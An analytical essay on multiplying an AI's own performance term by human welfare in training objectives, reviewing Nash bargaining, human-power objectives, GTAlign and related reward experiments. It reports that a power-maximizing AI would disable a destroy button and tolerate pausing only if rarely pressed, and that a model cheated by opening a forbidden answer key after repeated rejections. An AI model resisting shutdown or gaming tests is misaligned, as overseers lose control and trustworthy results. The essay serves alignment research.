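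The last step covers time and uncertainty. In the simplest version, each moment gets a penalty of 2^(−P), and the AI tries to keep the discounted total of these penalties low on average. Without discounting, two periods at P = 2 have a total penalty of 0.5, while one at P = 1 and one at P = 3 total 0.625, so steady power is better. A sure P of 2 is also better than a coin flip between 0 and 4, because its penalty is 0.25, while the coin flip's penalty averages 0.53. Further parameters adjust how averse the AI is to swings and risks.

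### The axioms behind the negative exponent

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for P from axioms, much as Nash derived the product. Some of the axioms are familiar, such as treating everyone alike and ignoring people whom a choice doesn't affect. Another requires that shrinking everyone's capabilities by the same factor never changes which outcome is better. Together these mean that, for a fixed population, the score must rank outcomes the same way as some member of the CES family, which includes both the sum and the product.

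Three further axioms favour a negative exponent:

- Inequality aversion: moving a bit of power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, without reversing their order, raises the score. Going from (1, 1,024) to (2, 512) does this. The sum falls and the product stays the same.
- Limited trade-off: if two people are equally powerful, some losses to one can't be made up by any gain to the other. Under the product, cutting Alice from two options to one is worthwhile once Bob has more than four.
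- Disempowerment focus: adding a person with unlimited power leaves the score unchanged. It would make the sum and the product infinite.

Any one of these is enough to exclude both the sum and the product, given the other axioms.

This protection weakens as more people stand to gain. At ξ = 1, if Alice and Bob both start with two options, no gain to Bob can justify taking away Alice's last choice. But if there are two other people, raising each of them from two options to five is enough to justify it. To rule this out for any gains to k other people, ξ has to be at least log₂(k + 1), which is about 20 for a million people. At that value, the rule is close to maximin.

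Someone who favors the product of A and H can also reject Heitzig and Potham's axioms. Moving one bit of power from one person to another halves the first person's options and doubles the second's, and it isn't obvious that this is always an improvement. Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme, and defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights. Their position is arguably easier to defend than taking the minimum of A and H, because they measure everyone's power in the same unit, bits.

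Power isn't the same as welfare, though, since a person with many options may still be lonely or in pain. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals people have and gives those goals more weight, which would make the setup more like an assistance game.

### What the AI would probably do

The paper is theoretical, and its predictions come from small models. In one, the AI decides how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. It limits the number because a longer menu leads to more mistakes. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably she chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options. Heitzig and Potham present this limit as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but with 19 options she would pick the one she wanted only about 53 percent of the time. With five options she would succeed 83 percent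 of the time, yet her power by the paper's measure would be lower, 1.8 bits compared with 2.4.

A more reassuring prediction is that if someone gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time, the AI should ask for confirmation once. With a discount factor of 0.99, this raises her capability from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because it adds delay and more chances to make a mistake.

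The AI would also tend to make commitments, so that people know what their commands will do, and to follow social norms that help people reach their goals. It would usually divide resources equally.

An AI with no term of its own might still not let people switch it off. In a model with a pause button and a destroy button, the AI usually disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It keeps the pause button working only if people don't press it too often. If people have 100 bits of power with its help and 90 without, the chance of a press at each step must stay below about 1 in 11. Leaving out the AI term therefore doesn't remove the incentive for self-protection, because an AI that is useful to people has a reason to keep running for their sake, or at least to preserve what it calculates their power to be.

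Heitzig and Potham plan to test the objective in a companion paper. The evidence so far comes from an experiment in an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), in which a robot shared a small grid world with a person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, and it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. That is encouraging, but the world had only one person and very few ways for things to go wrong.

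In larger settings, the AI would need an accurate model of who is affected and what they can do. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to write such models for nine simple games, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 ran correctly, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The average agreement was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some mismatches may be harmless, since one can describe the same game in more or less detail. But an AI that plans with the wrong model could take away options it doesn't know people have.

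The choice of measure matters too. An older measure, empowerment, captures how much a person's actions influence what happens next, whether or not that influence is useful to her. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that an assistant maximizing empowerment can choose an interface that controls many irrelevant details over one that lets the person reach every goal she might have. They don't claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

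### Other people and the operator

One reply is that A, the AI's term, may already stand for human interests, such as those of bystanders whom a user's request could harm and employees whom the operator has to pay.

Neglect of bystanders is a problem for assistants that serve one person. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained assistants to empower one person in small grid worlds and found that the assistants could greatly reduce another person's control. Empowering both people together reduced the problem but somewhat lowered the user's reward. The natural solution is to include bystanders in H, as Heitzig and Potham do, because adding a task score wouldn't protect them.

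It is harder to decide where the operator belongs in the formula. Its employees and shareholders are people, so their interests could also go into H, with the same weight as anyone else's. But a company that earns nothing from a system will stop running it, however good it is for users.

Heitzig and Potham suggest letting an AI work for a particular person or organization as long as its actions aren't expected to reduce people's power in the long run below its current level. This brings the operator's goals back into the objective, but the constraint prevents them from offsetting a loss of human power.

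### Should the AI's own welfare count?

I worry more about the reply that an AI may have interests. Several philosophers argue that there is a realistic possibility of AI systems being conscious and therefore mattering morally, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI systems might have wellbeing even without consciousness. Some common safety tests deceive a model about its situation, which would be ethically troubling if the model had interests. An objective that counted only human welfare would give those interests no weight.

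One objection to including A in the objective is that it may be impossible to measure. Xiao and colleagues argue that training shapes both a model and the signs we would use to judge its welfare, so a developer can create or suppress those signs at will. If A were a model's report of its own welfare, training on A × H could simply teach the model to give happier reports.

We can also separate what we owe an AI from what the AI should pursue. A nurse's welfare matters, but we don't want her to weigh her own comfort against a patient's health when she chooses a dose. Her employer protects her welfare with decent pay and time off. Developers could similarly have duties towards AI systems, such as avoiding training methods that might cause suffering, without giving those systems a reason to seek benefits for themselves. If an AI's welfare did belong in the objective, counting the AI as one party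 among many would be easier to defend than giving it as much weight as all of humanity.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason to care about A that doesn't depend on moral status. The paper uses "functional welfare" to mean welfare-like behaviour that varies with a model's estimate of how well it is doing at its goals. A model that has failed repeatedly may express frustration and start to cut corners, whether or not it feels anything.

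They tested this on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. After seven rejections of its answers, the model misbehaved in 65 percent of test situations, compared with 49 percent after seven neutral replies. Most of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. They then trained the model on its own correct maths solutions, with a narration of each step, and on examples of finding and fixing errors. After seven rejections, the version trained with neutral narration misbehaved 48 percent of the time. But its misbehaviour after neutral replies fell by about as much, so the training may have made it more obedient in general. When the researchers changed the model's internal activity to make it more "desperate", misbehaviour didn't rise, so it isn't clear that a state like frustration caused the rule-breaking.

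Even if it did, this would be a poor argument for multiplying. If a frustrated model harms people, the harm lowers H, so an objective with only H already gives the developer a reason to prevent it. Jhaveri and colleagues also want to keep functional welfare within a safe range rather than make models as happy as possible, because a very positive state may bring problems such as flattery. A × H, by contrast, rewards every increase in A.

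### Safe but useless?

An AI with no performance term might be harmless but useless, depending on what H measures. If H measures only harm, an assistant that refuses every request gets a perfect score. But in an assistance game, refusing useful work lowers the human's reward, so the robot has a reason to do the work well.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tested a related idea on coding assistants. They used a language model to find how much of the upcoming code was predictable at points in programs written by people. They then trained an assistant to write only that predictable code, leaving the next real decision to the programmer. The training used no user ratings and no score for whether the code worked.

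In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31 percent more often and deleted less of what they accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, success on difficult problems was on average nearly three times as high as with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation.

So an assistant can be useful without a separate reward for performance. But the assistant was trained on programs written by people, so it still learned from competent work. It also filled in routine code for someone who was writing the program herself. An agent that has to write the whole program can't stop at every decision, and its developer needs some way to tell good work from bad.

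Checking whether code runs is much easier than finding out whether it made anyone's life better, so a developer who wants only human welfare (H) in the objective can still use the task score as evidence about H. Suppose one version of an assistant scores 10 on tasks and another scores 5, but a careful study finds that the first gives users a welfare of 5 and the second gives them 9. A developer who treats the task score only as evidence would now ignore it and choose the second version, while one who multiplies the task score by welfare would choose the first, by 50 to 45.

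## Does training on a product give better assistants than training on a sum?

Even if every argument for multiplying is right, training on a product could produce a worse assistant than training on a sum, because training never finds the best possible model for a reward and gets closer with some rewards than with others. The most direct evidence comes from GTAlign, in which Zhu and colleagues trained the same model on a product, on a sum and on each term alone. The model trained on the product performed best, but much of its lead is hard to interpret.

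### How GTAlign works

Training started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, small even by 2025 standards. The training tasks were hard competition maths (Math), writing based on online articles (Medium), questions that may have more than one reading (Ambig-QA), and a mix of harmful and harmless requests (WildGuard). A larger model, Qwen3-32B, acted as the judge.

The model writes each reply in four parts. It first reasons about how different strategies would affect the user and itself. Then it fills in the payoff matrix, which has six cases because the user's question can be clear or vague and the model can respond in three ways: answering, asking a clarifying question, or answering and adding a follow-up question. Next it analyses the matrix and picks a strategy, and finally it writes the answer.

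The same answer-quality score makes up half of the human term H and two fifths of the AI term A. In maths, quality means a correct final answer, and for a harmful request it means declining and steering the user towards something safe. The two terms reward different lengths, 100 to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for H and 500 to 1,500 for A. Another two fifths of A measures how well the model follows GTAlign's four-part procedure.

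Zhu and colleagues trained four versions with different rewards. The table shows each version's average √(AH), which the paper calls social welfare, on test questions.

| Reward used in training | Math | Medium | Ambig-QA | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H only | 0.438 | 0.558 | 0.606 | 0.550 |
| A only | 0.413 | 0.464 | 0.698 | 0.632 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.426 | 0.554 | 0.701 | 0.682 |
| Product, √(AH) | **0.500** | **0.590** | **0.731** | **0.714** |

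The product-trained model beats the sum-trained model by 4 to 17 percent. This is expected, because only the product-trained model of the four was trained to maximize √(AH).

### The additive model loses at addition

The separate scores for H and A are more informative.

| Reward used in training | Math: H + A | Medium: H + A | Ambig-QA: H + A | WildGuard: H + A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H only | 0.378 + 0.519 = 0.897 | **0.472** + 0.664 = 1.136 | **0.735** + 0.500 = 1.235 | **0.751** + 0.442 = 1.193 |
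| A only | 0.303 + 0.642 = 0.945 | 0.261 + 0.839 = 1.100 | 0.561 + 0.877 = 1.438 | 0.531 + 0.771 = 1.302 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.292 + 0.626 = 0.918 | 0.397 + 0.780 = 1.177 | 0.618 + 0.798 = 1.416 | 0.620 + 0.804 = 1.424 |
| Product, √(AH) | **0.417** + 0.611 = **1.028** | 0.465 + 0.753 = **1.218** | 0.656 + 0.816 = **1.472** | 0.622 + 0.824 = **1.446** |

On three of the four datasets, the model trained on H alone has the highest H. So someone who cares only about user welfare, as GTAlign measures it, would usually do better to leave out the AI term.

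H is a rough measure. On WildGuard, the H-only model scored higher on H than the product-trained model (0.751 versus 0.622), yet it offered a safe alternative in response to only 64 percent of harmful requests, compared with 98 percent for the product-trained model. Half of H depends on length and reasoning time, which presumably made up for the H-only model's worse replies.

The product-trained model has the highest A + H on every dataset, even though the additive model was trained to maximize A + H. If additive training had worked as well as it could, no other model could have had a higher A + H on every dataset.

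One explanation is that a product is easier to learn from, which would be a real advantage. Another is that the additive run went badly. Zhu and colleagues report one figure per model, without repeated runs, but another of their tables gives a hint of the noise. It shows how a measure of the trade-off between A and H changes with the weights inside H, and it lists two sets of weights twice. One set scored 59.0 and 56.9 percent, and the other scored 55.8 and 58.7 percent.

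The paper's other comparisons have the same problem. One reply dominates another if it is at least as good on both A and H and better on one of them. Across the four datasets, the product-trained model's reply dominated the additive model's in 488 of 1,152 comparisons, and the reverse happened in 78. In the rest, each model won on one term. Dominance doesn't depend on an exchange rate between A and H, so it can't show which objective to prefer. When one reply dominates another, the sum and the product both favour it, so the 488 cases are further evidence that additive training fell short on its own objective.

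Two other measures are based on the frontier, the set of best trade-offs that any of the models reached. Coverage is the share of a model's replies that match or beat some point on the frontier, and hypervolume is the area under it. The product did better on both measures on Math and Ambig-QA, and the sum did better on Medium and WildGuard. On Medium, for example, coverage was 16.3 percent for the sum and 9.7 percent for the product. The models trained on the product were also closer to the frontier on average on all four datasets, though on Ambig-QA the difference was only 0.001.

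### Did the answers get better?

Answer quality is a fairer test, because both rewards include it. The product-trained model solved 49.8 percent of the Math problems, compared with 41.9 percent for the additive model. On 272 problems from a maths collection that neither had trained on, they solved 36.5 and 35.3 percent respectively, a difference of about three problems. The product-trained model was also slightly ahead on Medium and Ambig-QA.

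On WildGuard, its quality score is 0.980, compared with 0.609 for the other model. But when Zhu and colleagues had the judge classify the two models' behaviour on the same dataset, it rated 97.3 and 94.3 percent of their replies as appropriate. This smaller gap seems more believable. The two models' H scores are almost identical, although a quality gap of 0.37 should have moved H by nearly 0.19 on its own. The judge's scoring instructions are also inconsistent. They give a plain refusal 1 point and a refusal with a safe alternative 0.5, while calling the second preferable, and elsewhere the paper reverses these two scores.

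Three human raters also scored replies to 20 questions from each dataset from 1 to 5. The original model averaged 3.46, a version trained to imitate good examples averaged 3.73, and the product-trained model averaged 4.15. This is good evidence that GTAlign as a whole improves on imitation, but the raters never saw the additive model's replies, so their scores aren't evidence that multiplying works better than adding.

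The ratings also had a correlation of 0.77 with √(AH). Because answer quality makes up so much of both A and H, A + H would probably have correlated with the ratings about as well.

### The model writes both sides' payoffs

GTAlign's model also weighs the user's interests and its own while composing a reply. But it can't observe how the reply will affect the user, so it has to make up both sets of payoffs.

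During training, the model began giving the user and itself the same payoff in every case. Zhu and colleagues noticed that this made the exercise trivial. If both get 2 from one strategy and 3 from another, the second has the higher sum, product and minimum. They therefore changed the reward to require the two payoffs to differ. But a model could meet that requirement by writing 3.1 and 3.2, and different payoffs aren't necessarily accurate. The judge checks whether the model draws the right conclusion from its matrix, but doesn't compare the matrix with anything that happened to a user.

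The training prompt also tells the model to pick the strategy that will "maximize social welfare (LLM + user)", which is a sum, but the paper's main text says that the model maximizes the geometric mean. So the model that did best under a multiplied reward was instructed to add payoffs when choosing its replies. Adding suits the prompt better because payoffs can range from −5 to 5. Multiplying would give two payoffs of −3 a score of 9, the same as two payoffs of 3.

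An operator can also change the payoffs. If it switches from a subscription to charging by the word, it can pause the model after it writes the matrix, subtract the cost of a long reply from the user's payoffs, and let the model continue. In one example, this changed the model's response from a clarifying question to a direct answer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could use the same technique to favour itself. They regard the product as a safeguard because it falls to zero when user welfare does. However, this only helps if the numbers for user welfare are accurate.

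### Why a product and not a harmonic mean?

GTAlign's reward has to treat the two terms alike, rise whenever either term rises, and equal zero whenever either term is zero. Taken literally, the last two conditions conflict. If A is 0 and H rises from 1 to 2, the second condition requires the score to rise, but the third requires it to stay at zero. The conflict disappears if the second condition applies only when both terms are positive, which is the case Zhu and colleagues' proof covers. But the harmonic mean then meets all three conditions too, so choosing the product requires a further reason, such as scale invariance or experimental evidence. GTAlign's experiments include no model trained on the harmonic mean or the minimum.

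The zero veto also has little effect here, because GTAlign adds up the parts within each term. A wrong answer with ideal length, short reasoning, perfect format and a good payoff matrix gets 0.5 on H and 0.6 on A. Its reward is √0.3, or about 0.55, which is higher than the product-trained model's average on Math. A reply that helps with a harmful request could earn just as much. A developer who wants a veto on unsafe replies would have to multiply by the safety score itself, not by a total that includes it.

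### A sum whose weights move

When A and H are close, their geometric mean is almost the same as their ordinary average. For the wrong answer above, the geometric mean is 0.548 and the average is 0.550. The rewards differ mainly in how strongly they encourage raising each term when one is lower than the other.

On Math, the additive model averaged 0.292 on H and 0.626 on A. At that point, raising H by 0.01 adds about 0.0073 to √(AH), while raising A by 0.01 adds about 0.0034. A gain in H therefore counts about twice as much as an equal gain in A under the product, whereas the two count equally under the sum. Consistent with this, the product-trained model has a higher H than the additive model on all four datasets and a lower A on Math and Medium.

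A sum that gave H twice the weight might have done the same. GTAlign doesn't include one, which is probably the most important gap in the experiment. In the RVPO experiments on medical questions, an average with priority weights did about as well as a soft minimum, which gives some support to this possibility.

Lu and Jiang (2026) prove in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that a small training step raises an objective if that objective has a positive covariance with the combined score. If the covariance is negative, the step lowers the objective even while the combined score goes up.

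Suppose a model's replies average 8 on A and 4 on H. A has a variance of 4, H has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −1.5, so replies that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Under the sum, the covariance of H with the score is

Cov(H, A + H) = −1.5 + 1 = −0.5

and training lowers human welfare. Now take the product. For replies near the average, one more point of A adds about 4 to the product and one more point of H adds about 8, so

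Cov(H, AH) ≈ 4 × (−1.5) + 8 × 1 = 2

and human welfare rises. The same calculation for A gives 4 × 4 + 8 × (−1.5) = 4, so performance rises as well.

This is an advantage over the plain sum, but near the average the product acts like 4A + 8H, which ranks replies the same way as A + 2H. A developer who chose those weights for a sum would get the same training step. The product, however, sets the weights automatically and adjusts them as the averages change.

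### Bargaining over each training step

One can also apply Nash's rule to training steps instead of rewards. A method called Nash-MTL treats each objective as a bargainer whose gain is how much a step would improve it. It takes the step with the highest product of gains among all steps of a given size. The disagreement point is making no change.

Lu and Jiang tested nine existing methods, including Nash-MTL, on small language models. One test scored replies on helpfulness, following explicit instructions, and conciseness. The last column below is the product of the three average scores.

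| Method | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 | 0.45 |
| Sum, more weight on helpfulness | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 | 0.58 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 | 0.41 |

Nash-MTL has the lowest product of the three, and a sum with different weights has the highest. Nash-MTL's result is uncertain because its helpfulness score had a standard deviation of 0.31 across three runs. Helpfulness was also measured only by word count, capped at 150 words, so the model trained on the sum with the highest product may only have learned to write a little more.

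In a second test, the models had to solve maths problems accurately, clearly and briefly. On two models from the Qwen2.5 family, Nash-MTL and the equal-weight sum both lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy from their peak as replies became shorter. On a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, the sum lost 20 points, while Nash-MTL improved on all three objectives. Six of the other methods also improved on all three, so the result doesn't favour bargaining in particular. When Lu and Jiang switched to a different training algorithm, the sum no longer had this loss of accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B. The choice of base model and algorithm seems to have mattered more than whether the objectives were multiplied.

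They also tested whether changing the weights during training helps. Their method, COVER, adds the objectives but raises an objective's weight when its covariance with the training signal gets too low. It scored 0.714 on following instructions, compared with 0.676 when they fixed the weights at COVER's averages. But the fixed weights scored higher on helpfulness, 0.764 to 0.729. These results give a little evidence that the timing of the weight changes matters, but not much that it makes a model better overall.

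### Multiplying the properties of a molecule

Other researchers have multiplied scores that don't belong to different parties. Their experiments can show whether multiplying helps a model learn, but not whether an AI should have a term of its own.

In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 7 billion parameters to modify molecules for drug design. Each task involves three to five properties, such as the risk of liver damage or the ability to reach the brain. The model has to improve the properties that fall short, leave the others roughly as they are, and keep the new molecule similar to the original. The reward is the geometric mean of the property scores.

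Before this training, one model succeeded on 33.7 percent of familiar tasks. Training it on the ordinary average of the scores reduced this to 24.2 percent, while training it on the geometric mean instead raised it to 39.7 percent. Training on the average also made the new molecules much less like the originals. Gao and colleagues think the model was improving the easy properties and making the rest worse.

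This is better evidence for multiplying than GTAlign's main table, because the success rate is not the reward. But a molecule succeeds only if it meets every requirement at once, which suits a product, and nobody has shown that a good assistant has to do the same.

The comparison also put the average at a disadvantage because the properties have very different scales. The required improvement is 1.0 for one property and 0.1 or 0.2 for the others. Gao and colleagues later converted all the properties to a common scale from 0 to 1, which raised the geometric mean's success rate to 48.9 percent, but they report no run that averaged the converted scores. Some of the average's failure may therefore come from mismatched scales, which a developer can fix without multiplying the scores.

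A soft minimum did about as well as the product. With the same model, it succeeded on 47.0 percent of the familiar tasks. With a second model, it reached 43.4 percent, compared with 40.3 percent for the product.

### Multiplying clicks and sales

The largest use of a product reward so far may be in online shopping. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), by an e-commerce team at ByteDance, describes a system that chooses which goods, videos, livestreams and adverts to show a customer, and in what order. During training, the system generates 32 possible line-ups for each request, and a separate model scores each one for clicks, orders, sales value and the chance of a repeat purchase. The scores on each objective are then rescaled so that the best line-up gets about 1 and the worst gets 0.0001 rather than 0. The reward is a weighted geometric mean of the four rescaled scores.

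If the four weights were equal, a line-up that was best on three objectives and worst on the fourth would get a reward of 0.1. A plain average would give it 0.75.

The ByteDance team compared this reward with three alternatives, including GDPO, which standardizes each score before adding them. The table gives the gains over the company's previous system, as predicted by the scoring model.

| Training method | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
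|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted product | 7.7% | **31.3%** | **28.7%** |
| GRPO | 7.5% | 26.1% | 20.6% |
| GDPO | **14.9%** | 25.2% | 10.5% |
| HERO | 7.7% | 24.9% | 13.1% |

The product did best on orders and sales value, and GDPO did best on clicks. The results varied considerably from day to day, and the team doesn't regard the ranking as statistically established. The team also tuned the product's exponents, so it still had to decide how much each objective matters.

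The system then had a week-long trial with real customers, in which sales per user rose by 2.6 percent and repeat purchases by 2.0 percent. However, the trial replaced the entire old system, so these gains can't be credited to multiplying the objectives. All four objectives are also things the company wants, and meeting them doesn't establish that customers were better off.

In the trial, the version that scored higher on the training measure did worse in practice, which matters for every experiment that also uses the training measure as the test. The version trained with a single scoring model had a predicted gain in sales value of 33.7 percent, but actual sales per user rose by 1.4 percent. The version trained with several scoring models, with a small penalty when they disagreed, had a predicted gain of 28.7 percent, and actual sales per user rose by 2.6 percent.

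### Transforming only the safety score

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, a workshop paper by Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), comes closer to the trade-off that worries most developers, between helpfulness and harmlessness. Its reward is a sum that transforms only the harmlessness score. A positive score x counts as ln(x + 1), and a negative one counts double. A harmlessness score of 3 therefore adds about 1.4 to the reward, while a score of −3 subtracts 6.

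If this reward took the logarithm of both scores, it would be close to a product for positive scores, like soft maximin. It takes the logarithm of only one, so it is somewhere between a product and a sum.

The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on this transformed reward and separately on the plain sum, then used a larger Gemma model to judge the results. Leaving out ties, the judge preferred the version trained on the transformed reward 75 percent of the time on harmlessness and 52 percent on helpfulness. That version was therefore considerably safer than the one trained on the sum, and no less helpful.

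The logarithm, the part of the reward that most resembles a product, seems to have mattered least. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed it, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. When they kept the logarithm and removed the double penalty, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model often avoided answering questions.

### Which compromise do people prefer?

Even if a product and a well-weighted sum are equally easy to train on, people might find one of them fairer. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) studied this in *Intuitions of Compromise*, using decisions in which groups of people wanted different things. They compared the option with the highest sum of utilities to the option with the highest Nash product. Participants strongly preferred the compromises with the highest product.

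This gives some support for using Nash welfare to settle disagreements among users. The support for A × H is weaker, because the parties in the study were all groups of people. Even if people like a compromise, training a model on a product may not get it to reach that compromise.

Moore, Choi and Levine put the same choices to language models and found important differences between the models' judgments and people's. So a developer who lets a language model decide what is fair to both sides, as in GTAlign, where the model fills in the payoffs, may get a compromise that people would not choose.

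## Where zero is set, and who can move it

A developer who multiplies A by H doesn't need to choose a unit for either term, but does need to decide what counts as zero, and that choice can change which assistant scores highest. Suppose the people who run the welfare survey start counting from a lower point, so that every assistant's H rises by 10 although nobody's life has changed. X now scores 10 × 11 = 110, Y 6 × 14 = 84, and Z 4.5 × 14.5 = 65.25. A developer who was about to ship Y now ships X, the worst of the three for users. A developer who adds the scores picks X both times, because the sums for X, Y and Z rise from 11, 10 and 9 to 21, 20 and 19.

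Lowering the zero by c points adds c × A to each product. This added term rewards performance alone, so if c is large enough, the ranking depends almost entirely on performance. X overtakes Y if the zero drops by more than 3.5 points, and Z takes the lead if it rises by more than 2.5 points.

So the developer is still choosing an exchange rate between performance and welfare. With the original zero, one more point of H at Y is worth 1.5 points of A. After the survey changes, it is worth 0.43. The developer would have to write this rate down to add the scores, but can set it without noticing by multiplying them.

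The zero of A matters in the same way, and moving it can sometimes help. In the earlier example, a safe failure (A = 0, H = 10) and a takeover (A = 10, H = 0) both had a product of 0. If the developer lowers the zero of A by 2, so that doing nothing counts as 2, the safe failure scores 20 and the takeover still scores 0. Doing nothing then no longer forces the product to 0, and someone who cares mainly about people would have little reason to object.

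### At zero and below

A product objective can reward worse outcomes when a term can be negative. As with GTAlign's payoffs, two negative scores have a positive product, which grows as both get worse. If only A is negative, because the assistant is failing at its task, raising H lowers the product. With A at −2, for example, raising H from 3 to 5 changes the product from −6 to −10. Training on this score would teach the assistant to help people less whenever its work was going badly.

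Bargaining theory avoids the problem by excluding outcomes that leave any party worse off than its disagreement point. A training reward can't exclude them, because it has to score bad answers too.

When either A or H is zero, the product is zero whatever the other factor is. If an AI runs a chemical plant and a leak has already brought the nearby town's H to zero, the bottom of its scale, a second leak would leave the product unchanged, so the objective doesn't discourage it. The same problem can arise early in training. If a new model fails every task, so that A is always zero, its kind replies score the same as its cruel ones, and it has no way to learn the difference.

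When an objective multiplies many people's welfare scores, a single zero makes the product zero, whatever the other scores are. Suppose a company multiplies the scores of a thousand users, and its database records a 0 for one user who never answers the survey. Every version of the assistant then has a product of zero.

One repair is to leave out of the product anyone whose score can't rise above zero. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which asks how distant agents could cooperate without communicating, multiplies the gains of only those parties who could gain something, and requires that nobody fall below their disagreement point. Applied to A × H, this rule would maximize H alone if A were stuck at zero, which seems right. If H were stuck at zero, it would maximize A without letting H fall further. That would prevent the second chemical leak, but only if the welfare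 scale continued below zero so that someone could record the fall.

Scores just above zero cause a different problem. *Bentham or Nash?* (Ng, 1981) objects that a tiny change for someone with very low welfare, perhaps one they would hardly notice, can outweigh enormous changes for others. For example, raising one person from a millionth of a point to a thousandth multiplies the product by 1,000, while cutting nine other people from 10 points to 5 divides it by only 512. Making both changes therefore raises the product, even though one person gains less than a thousandth of a point and the other nine lose 45 points between them.

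Kaneko and Nakamura, whose derivation Ng examines, set zero at one of the worst states imaginable. Real people would seldom be close to it, so cases like this would be rare. But with everyone far above zero, the veto would also rarely matter, and for small changes the product would behave much like a weighted sum.

### How big should the floor be?

Developers usually deal with zeros by giving H a small positive floor. They can add a fixed amount to every score, or raise any score below a set minimum to that minimum, as the ByteDance team did when it gave the worst line-up 0.0001 instead of 0. Either way, the size of the floor determines how strong the veto is.

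If the developer adds a floor to H, how high must A be for an assistant that leaves H at zero to tie with Y (6, 4)?

| Floor added to H | A needed to tie with Y |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 24,006 |
| 0.01 | 2,406 |
| 0.1 | 246 |
| 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 8.4 |

Any floor below about 0.26 works as well as an absolute veto if A is a benchmark score with a maximum of 100, but no floor does if A is profit, because profit has no maximum.

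A floor is much weaker when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a developer maximizes the average logarithm of the product, H is normally 4, and an outcome that ruins people counts as 0.0001. A 1 percent chance of ruin then lowers the average by 0.01 × ln(40,000), or about 0.106, which an 11 percent rise in A would offset. Even with a floor of a billionth, a 25 percent rise would be enough. So a developer who thinks of the floor as a safeguard against disaster may be accepting substantial risk.

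Raising low scores to a minimum also makes all scores below it count the same, so the second chemical leak again goes unpenalized. Adding a constant avoids this as long as no score is too far below zero. Both methods also give up scale invariance unless the developer rescales the minimum or constant along with the scores. If the survey switches from 10 points to 100, a minimum or constant of 0.1 becomes ten times smaller relative to people's scores.

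### Candidates for zero

A meaningful zero would help, and there are several candidates. For illustration, the table assumes that people's welfare on the original scale is 3 with the current assistant, 2 with no AI, −10 for death, and −50 for the worst that other people could do to them. It shows the products for X, Y and Z with each of these as the zero for H.

| Zero for H | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
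| The status quo (3) | −20 | 6 | **6.75** |
| Life without the AI (2) | −10 | **12** | 11.25 |
| Death (−10) | **110** | 84 | 65.25 |
| The worst others could do (−50) | **510** | 324 | 245.25 |

If zero is set at death, which may seem natural for a rule meant to prevent catastrophe, most people's lives are worth so much that an assistant can make them considerably worse while changing H by only a few percent. H could also be negative again, because some people may be in a state they consider worse than death.

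A world with no people is an even stranger starting point. If a bargain must leave everyone at least as well off as that world would, one person who wants nobody to exist can block every alternative. One way around this is to work out the best compromise for each group that leaves out one person, then use each person's worst result across these compromises as their disagreement point. If 99 people want to exist and one wants them all gone, each of the 99 then exists with a probability of 99 percent. This limits that one person's influence, though many people would say that such a wish deserves no weight at all.

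Setting zero at the worst that others could do has one advantage, since almost any agreement improves on it. But for a person in a large group, zero is then a world in which everyone else devotes themselves to making her life as bad as possible. There seems to be little reason to make that the standard for what she deserves from an AI company.

The status quo is much easier to measure, and it gives the most protection in the table. However, it favours people who are already content, because they can refuse any change that would leave them worse off, however badly others are doing. Researchers found this problem when they built a "moral parliament", a model in which delegates for different moral views bargain over a budget. The results of Nash's rule were very sensitive to the default. When the default gave each delegate a share of the budget to spend freely, delegates struck few bargains,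 because each could already fund something that suited their view. A neutral zero produced more compromises, but many delegates would have preferred to keep their own share.

For an AI system, the best zero point is probably life without the AI, since comparing against it shows whether the system has done people any good. This baseline is difficult to measure, though, because nobody can observe how people would be doing without a technology they all use. It also depends on the date. In 2020, life without AI meant that other people did the work, but it would be a good deal worse after companies have closed the call centres and dismissed the translators.

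### Threats

In 1950 Nash took the disagreement point as given. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cases where each side can threaten the other. A party then gets a better bargain if it can raise its own payoff from disagreement or lower the other side's.

*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) describes this model in two stages. Each player first commits to a threat that they must carry out if talks fail. The two threats set the disagreement point, and the players then bargain from it under the original rule. Both players can work out in advance which agreement each pair of threats would lead to, so choosing a threat is itself a contest in which each side has a best strategy.

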